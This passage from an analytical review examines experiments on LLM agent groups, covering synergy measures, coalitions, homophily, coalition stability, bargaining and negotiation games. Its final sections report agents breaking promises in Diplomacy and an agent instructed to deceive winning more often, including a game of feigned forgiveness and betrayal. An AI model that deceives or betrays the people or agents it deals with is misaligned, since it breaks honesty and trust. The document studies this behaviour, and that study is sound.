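which averages 2k when there is no effect. If all 600 groups had p = 0.2, none would be significant, but the sum would be about 1,931 instead of 1,200, and the combined p-value would be far below 10⁻¹⁶. Many small deviations in the same direction are enough. Riedl's data fit this picture, because more than three quarters of the groups scored above the median of their own shuffled data before any trend removal. The typical excess was small, with a median of 0.19 bits, or 0.07 bits after Riedl removed linear trends.

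The groups had separate random seeds and targets, so it is reasonable to treat them as independent. The shuffle is the weak point. If it removes an ordinary feature of the game, such as agents' habit of holding a number or their shared reaction to the announcement, every group's p-value moves slightly in the same direction, and combining 600 of them makes the result look overwhelming. The combined test is good evidence that real games differ consistently from shuffled ones, but it can't identify the cause or establish synergy in any particular group.

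### Other models and human players

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each prompt.

| Model | Success, plain | Success, persona | Success, theory of mind | Macro criterion, combined p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 0.662 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

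Personas raised the success rate of every model. Adding the theory-of-mind instruction then lowered it for all models except Llama 70B. Combined tests of pairwise synergy were highly significant for all four models, but the macro criterion gave mixed results.

A combined p-value of 1.000 means that the individual p-values were systematically high, since without any effect the combined value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Most Llama 8B groups were stuck in oscillation, which would explain the high values, either because redundancy lowered their scores or because shuffling blocks barely changed their games. Between 80% and 92% of these groups had significantly differentiated agents, but they still rarely succeeded.

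Qwen3 agents tended to reason in endless loops when the feedback contradicted their halving strategy. To stop this, Riedl instructed them to repeat their last guess after re-evaluating it more than once. Repeating a guess is a useful strategy in this game, so Qwen3's results are not directly comparable with the others.

People use that strategy without instruction. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared Roberts and Goldstone's human groups with groups of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash agents. In games where players learned the size of the error, 19% of people in groups of 10 to 17 kept one number for the whole game, but no agent did. Agent groups also overcorrected, changing their total by an average of 139% of the error, compared with 77% for human groups. At 139%,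 a total that was 100 too high would next be 39 too low.

The game becomes easy when most players keep their numbers fixed. With a target of 55, nine players can stay at 5 while the tenth searches alone until it reaches 10. This is a perfect division of labour with no synergy. The nine constant players carry no information about the next error, and everything predictable about it comes from the tenth, so the macro criterion and G₃ are both 0. Riedl and Rosas likewise associate division of labour with unique information. A group can therefore have useful, complementary roles that none of these synergy tests would detect.

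### Predictability and basins of attraction

Riedl says the theory-of-mind prompt moves groups into a "deep basin of attraction". The evidence is a measure called Total Stability, which is I₃ divided by the entropy of the macro signal. Riedl splits that signal into two equally common values, which makes its entropy about 1 bit, so Total Stability nearly equals I₃.

Riedl offers I₃ as a proxy for Lyapunov stability, the property that a system starting near a state remains near it. But I₃ measures only how well the present predicts the next round, and a group that oscillates around the target without ever reaching it is also predictable. To find a basin, researchers would have to change several agents' guesses for one round and see whether the group returned. The game also stops at the first correct total, so researchers can't observe whether a group would stay there. Flint and colleagues had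 better grounds for using the term "basin", because their mean-field model of the naming game calculates which starting populations lead to which convention.

All contact between agents in the game passes through one announcement, so the data can't show that one agent responded to another in particular. Riedl and Rosas advise researchers to rule out shared cues before attributing synergy to interaction. Researchers could do this by giving each group the announcements recorded in another group's game. The agents would still share a prompt and a stream of feedback, but their guesses would no longer affect the announcements. Any synergy that disappeared would have depended on that feedback loop.

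## What counts as a coalition

Writers on agent groups use words like "tribe", "faction" and "coalition" for anything from agents with similar habits to agents that plan together. Four definitions cover most of this usage, and each requires more evidence than the one before it. Suppose six agents, A to F, order parts from the same warehouse, and A, B and C always order early in the morning.

- Likeness: the agents behave alike. A, B and C order early because each has a prompt that tells it to.
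- Favouritism: the agents treat one another better than they treat the rest. When A has a spare part to give away, it offers it to B or C before D.
- Coupling: the agents' states depend on one another more than on the rest. When B starts ordering in the afternoon, A and C follow, but D, E and F carry on as before.
- Shared plan: the agents act together against or apart from others, and each does its part because it expects the others to do theirs. A buys up the whole stock while B and C hold back, and the three then divide the parts so that D gets none.

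A group of agents can meet a stricter definition of a coalition without meeting a looser one. Two rivals that respond to each other's price cuts every time are tightly coupled but do not help each other. Partners in a plan may behave quite differently, as A and B do in the last example. Similar behaviour is still the weakest evidence of a coalition, because shared training or prompts can produce it without any contact between the agents.

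### Tribes whose members never met

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports that "tribes" emerge among agents that share a limited resource, such as electricity. In each round, three or four agents decide whether to request one unit, and the system can supply only one or two. An agent scores +1 if it requests a unit and demand stays within capacity, or if it holds back and demand exceeds capacity. Otherwise it scores −1. The agents know the capacity, the number of players and the total demand in recent rounds. They cannot send messages, and they don't know who the other players are or even that they are language models. Each agent has one of six personality settings, such as risk-averse, optimist or neutral.

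The study's 43 runs lasted 30 to 100 rounds and included 154 agent instances. Mori and Johnson described each instance by five numbers, such as how often it requested a unit. They then grouped the instances into three clusters using k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters.

| | Aggressive | Conservative | Opportunistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agent instances | 27.3% | 24.7% | 48.1% |
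| Rounds in which the agent requested a unit | 59% | 20% | 85% |
| Longest spell without getting one, in rounds | 10.6 | 73.5 | 35.0 |
| Rounds in which it requested and the system overloaded | 21% | 18% | 74% |

These tribes are types of agent rather than groups, because the clustering pooled instances from separate runs. An "opportunistic" agent had shared a game with at most three of the other 73 members of its tribe. An agent's type also correlated with its prompt. Of the risk-averse agents, 58% were conservative, while 73% of the optimists and 74% of the agents told to expect trends to continue were opportunistic. Run length also affects how an agent is classified, since an agent in a 30-round run cannot go 73 rounds without a unit.

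Agents in the same run affect one another slightly, because every request changes the total demand figure that all of them read next. That total doesn't show who made the requests, so an agent cannot respond to its own tribe differently from the rest. The tribes therefore meet the definition of likeness but not favouritism.

### Correlated reasoning and overload

With four agents and a capacity of two, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds. The smaller ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%. Four agents each deciding by coin toss would overload it in 31.25%.

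Mori and Johnson acknowledge that their runs varied several things at once, including the personality prompts and how randomness was added. They give no confidence intervals for the comparison. The prompts alone could produce a gap of this size. In runs where three agents on larger models shared one personality and had a capacity of one, overload ranged from 25% for risk-averse agents to 89% for optimists.

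Their explanation for the overload is correlated reasoning. If demand has been low for two rounds, agents that reason alike all conclude that there is room, and all request a unit at once. When N agents each request with probability p, and any two agents' choices have correlation ρ, the variance of total demand is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For four agents with p = 1/2, the variance of total demand is 1 if they choose independently and 4 if they always choose alike. Average demand is two in both cases, but agents that always choose alike make either no requests or four, so the overload rate rises from 31.25% to 50%.

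Correlation cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the larger models' agents must also have requested too often. An overload takes at least three requests, so an overload rate of 72.5% implies an average demand of at least 3 × 0.725, or about 2.2, which is above the capacity of two. Hardly any correlation is needed to explain the optimists' overload, since three independent agents that each request 80% of the time would overload a capacity of one in 90% of rounds. Mori and Johnson's measure of diversity also suggests that the optimists' choices were almost uncorrelated. It was about 2.98 for them, and it equals 3 when three agents' choices are uncorrelated.

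The types are also hard to reconcile with the overload figures. In one set of runs with four agents on larger models, the clustering put 19 of 20 agents in the aggressive type, whose members on average contributed to an overload in only 21% of rounds. That figure and an overload rate of 72.5% can hardly describe the same runs, because if a system of four agents overloads in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent must contribute in at least 54%.

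### Favouring one's own kind

Li, Liu and Feng (2025) tested whether personas change whom an agent follows in *From Single to Societal*. In one task, two agents began with conflicting answers to a science question, and each could revise its answer after reading the other's. In the other task, one agent tried to change another's view on a contested claim. The researchers gave different personas the same prepared opening texts, so the content could not explain differences between personas. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

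The researchers studied one persona at a time by pairing an agent that had a persona with one that had none. They measured a persona's trustworthiness by how often the other agent adopted its position, and its insistence by how often it kept its own position. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring personas in a set averaged 6.7 percentage points for trustworthiness and 4.7 for insistence. The largest gap appeared when Gemini agents argued over claims. They adopted the position of a Black persona in 47.5% of cases and that of a White persona in 34.6%.

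Li and colleagues conclude that agents trust male and White personas less and that these personas insist less on their own views. But on science questions, DeepSeek agents trusted male personas most (55.2%) and female personas least (52.6%), and Gemini's White personas were among the most insistent when they argued over claims.

Next, both agents received personas. The table shows how often an agent adopted its partner's position, first across all pairs of personas and then in pairs where both agents had the same persona.

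| Task and model | Gender, all pairs | Gender, same persona | Race, all pairs | Race, same persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, GPT-4o | 68.1% | 71.8% | 64.0% | 69.8% |
| Persuasion, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.5% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 46.0% |
| Persuasion, DeepSeek-V3 | 72.3% | 79.8% | 75.9% | 79.2% |
| Science, GPT-4o | 85.9% | 86.3% | 84.6% | 86.5% |
| Science, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.3% | 56.5% | 60.5% | 58.0% |
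| Science, DeepSeek-V3 | 54.7% | 56.9% | 56.9% | 62.6% |

In persuasion, sharing a persona raised conformity by 3.3 to 12.3 points. On science questions the effect was mostly small, and for race personas on Gemini it was negative. Every persona appears equally often in the averages for pairs that share a persona and pairs that don't, so the gap can't come from some personas being more persuasive or easier to persuade. The gap is good evidence of favouritism, at least in arguments about opinions. But most of these agents met one partner for one round, so no subgroup could form.

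Even meaningless labels can produce favouritism. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) divided eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In one test, an agent with no record of earlier play split ten points between one member of each group. GPT-4.1 mini agents gave their own group 6.23 points more than the other. When they could also keep points for themselves, the difference fell to 1.84. These agents showed favouritism without coupling, because they responded to a label and not to anything the others had done.

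Ten rounds of play with the others then added 3.77 points to the difference, because the agents copied what they had seen their group do. Chen found this by writing the histories instead of letting the agents generate them. On all 15 OpenAI models tested, favouritism nearly vanished after a history in which the groups shared equally, and reversed after one in which the agent's own group favoured the other side.

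Newer models did not consistently show less favouritism than older ones. After ordinary play, most of the GPT-5 models tested favoured their own group more than GPT-4.1 mini did. But GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no favouritism, and Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. However, Astra responded strongly to a scripted history in which the groups were already polarised, so an even-handed agent may start to take sides when the agents around it do.

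### When agents choose their own ties

If agents prefer similar partners and can choose whom to talk to, their preferences could divide a population into subgroups. Network researchers call the tendency to link with similar others homophily. In *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, Papachristou and Yuan (2024) gave agents profiles from real networks and had them choose contacts from lists of 5 or 15 candidates. They estimated how much the choice depended on a candidate's popularity, its similarity to the agent and the number of contacts the two shared. A positive number in the table means the feature made agents more likely to choose a candidate.

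| Network | Model | Popularity | Similarity | Shared contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook friendships at Caltech | GPT-4o mini | 0.34 | 2.13 | 0.44 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Phone calls in Andorra | GPT-4o mini | 0.54 | 3.47 | −0.09 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 1.94 | −0.15 |
| Calls and texts within a company | GPT-4o mini | 1.38 | −0.85 | 0.87 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | −2.44 | 1.13 |

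For GPT-4o mini in the Caltech network, an increase of one standard deviation in similarity multiplied a candidate's odds of being chosen by about 8.4 (e<sup>2.13</sup>), while the same increase in popularity multiplied them by 1.4. Similarity was usually the strongest influence in the friendship and phone networks. In the company network, where the profiles distinguished managers from subordinates, agents preferred popular candidates and candidates unlike themselves. Papachristou and Yuan compare this to employees seeking out managers to advance their careers.

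The information in the list strongly affects whom a new agent chooses. In *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) collected more than a million such choices from four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. When the list gave only each member's number of connections, new agents mostly chose the best-connected members. When it also gave one personal attribute, they shifted towards members who shared it, most strongly for political orientation. Even trivial attributes can have this effect. In one of Papachristou and Yuan's experiments, favourite colours produced about as much homophily as hobbies.

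Without a list, having similar personas mattered much less. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) let 50 agents on Qwen3.5-122B post and send messages on three simulated social platforms. The agents had different personas but no task, and the researchers ran the same world ten times. In every run, agents had contact with many others early on, but only a few pairs went on to communicate for at least seven hours in a row.

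Similar personalities did not predict which pairs of agents would last, but what the agents expressed when they first met did so modestly. The researchers scored emotions and traits from the model's hidden states during each pair's first two hours of contact. Pairs whose expression was both similar and unusually strong were more likely to last, at 1.24 times the normal rate for emotions and 1.30 times for traits. The normal rate was only 4.2%, so most of these pairs still stopped talking. The scores did not improve predictions once the researchers knew how much a pair talked.

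Alisch and colleagues found that the number of pairs that formed in at least five of the ten runs was 2.7 times what the agents' general sociability would predict. This held only in their main set-up, not with the other models and sets of personas they tried. Lasting pairs show coupling without a shared plan, since each agent keeps responding to the other even though the researchers gave them no joint goal.

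On Chirper, a social network for language-model agents, similarity does seem to come before contact. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) reports that agents already tended to post similar content when one began to follow the other, so later contact cannot explain all of the likeness. This is compatible with Alisch and colleagues' result, because posts are something an agent expresses, not a fixed trait. The preference for similarity can also change. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Chirper agents first tended to follow others with a similar gender presentation, later weakly preferred different ones, and then went back to similar ones.

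### Factions and coordinated exits

Labels can divide a group even when nobody gains from the division. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) mixed agents from up to five open-weight model families, including Gemma 4, GPT-OSS and Qwen3.6. Groups of 9 to 25 agents had to either elect a leader with three quarters of the votes or vote repeatedly on whom to remove. In each round, every agent cast a vote and sent it, with a short message, to two others of its choice.

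One study measured how often an agent's next vote matched the vote a peer had just sent it, and looked for communities of agents that agreed. The communities split by model family in every experiment where agents could see one another's family, and in none where they couldn't. The researchers also shuffled the labels so that, for instance, an agent running on Qwen appeared as Gemma. The communities then followed the false labels, which rules out shared training as the cause. Groups with labels needed on average 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens than groups without them, and their success rate was 81% rather than 96%.

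Del Giudice and colleagues call a group factional only if agents favour peers with the same label and the whole network also divides along those labels. This standard is stricter than favouritism alone, but matching votes do not show that the agents influenced each other. Two agents labelled Gemma might both vote for a Gemma candidate because of the label, regardless of their messages to each other. Replaying a vote with the peer's message replaced by filler would show whether the message affected the vote.

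*Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) studied a version of Mori and Johnson's problem in which agents could talk. The El Farol problem concerns people who want to go to a bar only if it isn't crowded. Twenty GPT-4o agents moved around a grid with a bar in the middle, and the bar became uncomfortable once 12 were inside. They could exchange messages with agents up to five units away. They all started with empty memories and the same prompt, which set no task.

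In ten runs, the agents gathered in a cluster before they filled the bar. When the researchers replaced the bar with a library, this delay disappeared and agents mostly went in alone. Unlike the agents in Mori and Johnson's tribes, those in a cluster were in the same place and read one another's messages. The role of the messages is less clear, because Takata and colleagues varied the venue but not the ability to talk. Text about bars often describes people meeting friends there, so each agent might have waited outside without any invitation.

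Hashtags such as "#collaboration" also spread among the agents. Takata and colleagues point out that the number of agents leaving the bar began to fall slightly before the first hashtag appeared, so the hashtag did not start the decline.

Another run, with different starting positions, comes closest to a shared plan. The agents talked outside, entered together and found the bar crowded. After more discussion, several subgroups left together, which made the bar comfortable for those who stayed. However, every agent inside a crowded bar receives the same notice that the bar is uncomfortable, and copies of one model might leave at the same moment for that reason alone. If the exit was a plan, replaying the run without one member's agreement should make the others less likely to leave. The relay that one agent organised in Wang and colleagues' research teams was a clearer shared plan, but it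 included the whole team, so it did not separate a subgroup from the rest.

### Parties with built-in loyalties

In simulations of party politics, coalitions have an explicit joint programme, but the researchers usually decide much else about them. *Digital Pantheon*, by Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, simulated the negotiations that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B on each party's manifesto and trained it to prefer partisan answers to neutral ones. During the talks, software added relevant manifesto passages to each agent's prompt to limit what it could concede. The researchers fixed the coalition's membership from the start as the three parties that had governed in reality: N-VA, CD&V and Open Vld.

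The agents negotiated 22 policy topics over four rounds each. A separate agent, the formateur, drafted the agreement. To measure each party's influence, the researchers had another model trace every provision back to the manifestos. A party earned three points for a proposal that was adopted unchanged, two for one adopted in weaker form and one for a share in a compromise.

| Party | Share of influence | Share of the coalition's seats |
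|---|---|---|
| N-VA | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| CD&V | 31.8% | 27.1% |
| Open Vld | 28.2% | 22.9% |

All three simulations produced the same ranking, but they also used the same formateur, which ran on N-VA's model and had each party's voting power in its prompt. In early tests, a formateur without the partisan training favoured moderate parties even though it had the same information about voting power. N-VA's lead may therefore depend on which model wrote the draft. Running the talks with a formateur based on CD&V's model would test this.

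On average, 9.9% of the provisions in the simulated agreements had a full equivalent in the real agreement, and another 35.9% had a partial one. Gemma 3 was trained years after the real agreement appeared, so it may have learned some of the matching provisions from its training data. About 22% of the simulated provisions came from neither the manifestos nor the parties' opening positions, and three quarters of those were absent from the real agreement.

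Van Mulders and colleagues can show how agents divide up a programme when their loyalties and partners are given, but not why those partners would choose one another. An experiment on coalition formation would have to include the other parties in parliament and let the agents decide whom to negotiate with. It would also have to record what each party could get from a different coalition, since that determines whether it has a reason to leave.

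## When a coalition holds together

To study when members have a reason to leave a group, game theorists use hedonic games, which the economists Jacques Drèze and Joseph Greenberg introduced in 1980. In a hedonic game, each agent cares only about who is in its own group, not about how the other agents arrange themselves. The outcome is a partition in which each agent belongs to exactly one group, possibly a group of one. A partition can be stable in three senses:

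- Nash stability: no agent would prefer to move to another existing group or to be alone. The group it joins has no say.
- Individual stability: no agent can make a move that it prefers without making some member of the group it joins worse off.
- Core stability: no set of agents could form a new group that every one of them prefers to its present group.

Suppose three agents can lift a piano only if all three help. Each gains 5 points if they lift it, gets 0 alone, and loses 1 point to wasted effort in a pair. If all three are alone, the partition is Nash-stable, because an agent that joins another loses a point. It is not core-stable, because all three would gain by joining together at the same time.

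### One agent wants company, the other doesn't

Some games have no Nash-stable partition. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, give an example with a highly skilled agent H and a less skilled agent L. Alone, H gets 0.85 and L gets 0.25. Together, they get 0.32 each. L therefore gains by joining H, but H then gains by leaving, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

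Individual stability would stop L from chasing H, because it rules out moves that make the group being joined worse off, and L's joining would make H worse off. Staying apart is also core-stable, since H would never agree to form the pair.

The numbers come from a formula for the value of a group S with |S| members:

v(S) = coverage(S) − 0.15 × |S|<sup>1.3</sup>

A group's coverage is the average, across skills, of the best score any member has on each skill. The group's value depends on its coverage and the cost of coordination, and the members share this value equally. In the example, H scores 1 on the only skill and L scores 0.4, so L adds nothing to the coverage but receives half the value.

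Guo and colleagues also work through an example with three agents and three skills. The agents' scores are (0.68, 0.30, 0.40), (0.40, 0.65, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.40, 0.76).

| Group | Coverage | Cost | Value per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Agent 2 alone | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Agent 3 alone | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.02 |

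Guo and colleagues compare only the pair with the full group, to show that a larger group can cover more skills and still be worth less to its members. They leave out the value each agent gets alone, which is about three times what it gets in the pair. The other two pairs give only 0.12 per member. Every agent therefore does best alone, and the only partition that is stable in any of the three senses is the one with no cooperation.

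### 2,400 episodes of group formation

In the experiment, six agents formed groups to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. Two agents ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. In each round, the agents considered whether to stay in their group or switch, and at most one moved. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move or after 30 rounds. Guo and colleagues then asked each agent three times about each alternative group, and counted the partition as Nash-stable if no agent's majority answer favoured a move.

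Each of the six methods ran for 400 episodes. The paper's own method, Coalition-of-Thought, prompts an agent to list each group's skills, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate performance and coordination costs, and then state a preference. Consistency in the table is how often an agent gave the same preference when asked again.

| Method | Nash-stable | Consistency | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
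| Random groups | 28.3% | – | 0.58 |
| Standard prompt | 41.8% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Greedy choice of the highest value per member | 52.1% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Majority vote over several lines of reasoning | 62.7% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The experiment has the same problem as the three-agent example. With the six agents' published skill scores, the formula gives each agent between 0.51 and 0.57 alone and at most 0.19 in a pair. Even two agents with perfect scores on every skill would get only 0.32 each. The only stable partition under the formula therefore has every agent working alone, but the groups formed under Coalition-of-Thought averaged 2.1 members.

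In one episode that ended in a supposedly stable partition, agent 1 started alone, with a value of 0.57. It joined agents 2 and 3 because its mathematics complemented their factual knowledge, and its value fell to 0.04. The figure of 73.2% therefore measures how often the agents said they didn't want to move, whether or not they had a reason to.

### Why the existence theorem doesn't apply

Guo and colleagues allow for mistakes by giving each agent an error margin ε. An agent always chooses the better of two groups if their values to the agent differ by more than ε, but may choose either if the difference is smaller. They estimate ε at 0.14 for Claude 3, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama 3.

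Their theorem guarantees that a Nash-stable partition exists under four conditions:

- Any two groups that an agent could be in give it either the same value or values at least δ apart.
- The error margin ε is less than δ/2.
- Whenever an agent gains by moving, the total value of all groups rises.
- Replacing a member with one that is at least as good at every skill never lowers a group's value.

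The proof is short. With an error margin this small, agents move only when they actually gain, so every move raises the total. There are finitely many partitions, so the moves must end, and they can end only at a partition that no agent would leave. The game with H and L violates the third condition because the total falls from 1.10 to 0.63 when L joins H.

Guo and colleagues put δ at about 0.08 in their experiment, so ε would have to be below 0.04. They acknowledge that their agents' margins are several times larger than that. But δ is actually about 0.003, because agent 1 gets 0.182 in a pair with agent 2 and 0.185 in a pair with agent 3, so ε would have to be below 0.002.

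The third condition also fails, although Guo and colleagues report checking it for every possible move. If agent 1 leaves agent 6 to join agent 4, its value rises from 0.177 to 0.190, but the total for the three agents falls from 0.907 to 0.894. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a stable partition in this setting, though one still exists because everyone can work alone.

The error margins also can't explain why the agents formed groups. Each of the six gets at least 0.33 more alone than in its best group, which is more than any of the estimated margins. Agents that fitted the definition would never have joined a group. These agents must have judged groups by something other than the formula, perhaps by how well a team's skills sounded together.

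### Consistent but poor choices

For agents with larger error margins, Guo and colleagues offer a lower bound on the probability of a stable outcome:

Pr(Nash-stable) ≥ p<sup>K</sup> × q<sup>N−K</sup> × γ

Here p is an agent's consistency on the K close decisions, q is its consistency on the other N − K decisions, and γ is the probability that agents who choose consistently reach a stable partition. With p = 0.86, K = 5, q = 0.98, N = 15 and γ = 0.90, the bound is 0.35.

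The observed rate of 73.2% is well above this bound, but that is a weak test because many results would pass it. The value of γ also comes from the experiment's own episodes. If γ were at the theory's minimum of 0.38, the bound would be only about 0.15.

The idea behind the bound is sound, though. If the three agents in the worked example always claim to prefer the largest group, they form the full group and stay in it, although each gets 0.02 there and at least 0.30 alone. If they instead start alone and each correctly chooses to stay alone nine times in ten, their choices are much better, but at least one of them wants to move in 27% of rounds (1 − 0.9³). However, consistency cannot create a stable partition where none exists, so H and L would still chase each other forever even if both were perfectly consistent.

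The experiment can't show that consistency matters more than good judgement, because consistency and the quality of the agents' choices rose almost exactly together across the prompting methods (r > 0.99). Shared training may also contribute to stability. Teams in which all six agents ran on Claude 3 were stable in 81.2% of episodes, more often than mixed teams. Copies of one model may tend to choose the same groupings, which would make a partition look settled even if no agent was responding to another.

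A stable partition will probably last, which is useful if the agents have work to finish, but it may still be worse for everyone than another partition, as in the piano example. In the experiment, the Claude 3 teams were more stable than the mixed teams but less accurate (0.74 against 0.81). When Guo and colleagues doubled the cost coefficient from 0.10 to 0.20, stability rose from 70.1% to 74.8%, while the average group shrank from 2.4 members to 1.8 and accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.76. Part of the stability thus came from agents cooperating less. The fall in accuracy also suggests that working together was more useful than the formula implies, so its coordination costs may be too high.

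### Dividing a prize by majority vote

In these games, an agent's value depends only on who is in its group. Coalitions are harder to hold together when the members can also bargain over their shares. Suppose A, B and C must divide 100 points, and any two of them can impose a split. A and B agree to take 50 each. C then offers B 60 and keeps 40. A now has nothing, so it offers C 50 and keeps 50. That leaves B with nothing, so B has a reason to make the next offer.

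No split is core-stable. If a pair has less than 100 points between them, they can take all 100 and both gain, so a stable split would have to give every pair at least 100. Adding up the three pairs' totals counts each player's points twice, so the sum is 200, but a stable split would need at least 300.

Rules about who makes offers and what happens when an offer fails can end the cycle. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) describes three legislators, Alice, Bob and Carol, who have at most three rounds to divide a dollar. Carol can expect nothing if the first offer fails, so in theory she accepts an offer that gives Alice the whole dollar.

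In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) tested how the voting rule affects agents. In each game, three agents represented different groups. One agent, the proposer, chose a plan from a menu, all three voted, and each group got a fallback payoff if the plan failed. GPT-4.1 agents played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted, although one plan on each menu would have benefited everyone. Each game had two versions, which differed in the messages the proposer saw.

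Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and each left one group worse off than the fallback. When all three votes were necessary, only two offers passed, and both benefited everyone. Requiring all three votes protected the group that would have been worse off, but mostly by preventing agreement.

Ali used Qwen3-Next-80B in a further 60 games, which required unanimity. The agent whose group stood to lose always asked for a plan that would benefit everyone. In one game, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the three groups, and the second agent asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The first agent instead offered one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second agent vetoed it, so the first agent's group got 41 points when it could have had 51.

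Agreements that benefited everyone rose from 6 of 60 games to 31 of 60 when the proposer could see how many groups would gain from each plan. Voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone and blocked all 83 that would have hurt one group, so the failures came from the proposers' choices. Half the plans on each menu benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered such a plan in about 30 games. Showing the counts therefore brought proposers from well below chance to about chance.

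### Promises in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy leaves much more room for betrayal than a coalition that lasts for one vote. As Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, seven players compete for a majority of 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private, and their agreements are not binding.

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) counted the promises broken by four models, each of which played France in eight games. One GPT-4o judge picked out France's promises, and another checked them against France's next orders. The table shows the share of each kind of promise that each model broke.

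| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support for another's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

The average rate ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models break the promises that would most limit their freedom.

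Incompetence could produce the same pattern. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but keeping a promise of support requires a correct order at the right time. The judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid, with support orders invalid especially often. The agents' private diaries could help separate planned betrayals from failed attempts to keep a promise.

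Breaking promises had no clear relation to success. In 20-game tests against six agents running on a weaker model, Kimi K2 scored an average of 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 39.5, a difference well within the margin of error. The score combines survival, supply centres and a bonus for an early win.

Negotiation may hold back a strong player. OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points without messages (p = 0.021), but by only 0.65 points with them (p = 0.79). Duffy and colleagues suspect that good relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) likewise reports that o1 did much worse in Diplomacy when players could negotiate, and that models often kept communicating in simple patterns after betrayals or new alliances.

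### Whether deception pays

Comparing models can't show whether deception helps, because the models also differ in skill. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead changed one agent's instructions at a time. In the game, four players fight over a map of 12 territories. Each has a secret objective to control two particular regions, and the first to do so wins. Players can negotiate in private and send troops to help one another, but their deals are not binding.

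One game shows how an alliance can form and break several times. Yellow hid a conflicting objective from Blue, allied with both Blue and Green, and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. Blue later betrayed Yellow. Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, accepted its support, and won by betraying Blue on turn 17.

The agents ran on six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The table shows how often the agent with the changed instructions won from 162 starting positions.

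| Change to one agent | Win rate | p-value against no change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | – |
| Cannot negotiate | 12.3% | 0.013 |
| Told to deal with only one opponent | 16.7% | 0.10 |
| Told to negotiate more aggressively | 30.9% | 0.024 |
| Told to seek more support | 30.9% | 0.041 |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 0.017 |

Being able to make deals clearly helped, at least when the other three players could too. The instruction to deceive also helped, mainly through means other than breaking deals. The share of negotiations in which the agent sent a deceptive message rose from 21.1% to 83.0%, while the share of agreements it kept fell only from 70.6% to 62.2%, so much of the extra deception must have taken other forms, such as hiding plans. The three opponents didn't have the instruction, and since only one player can win, four deceivers could not all have gained from it.

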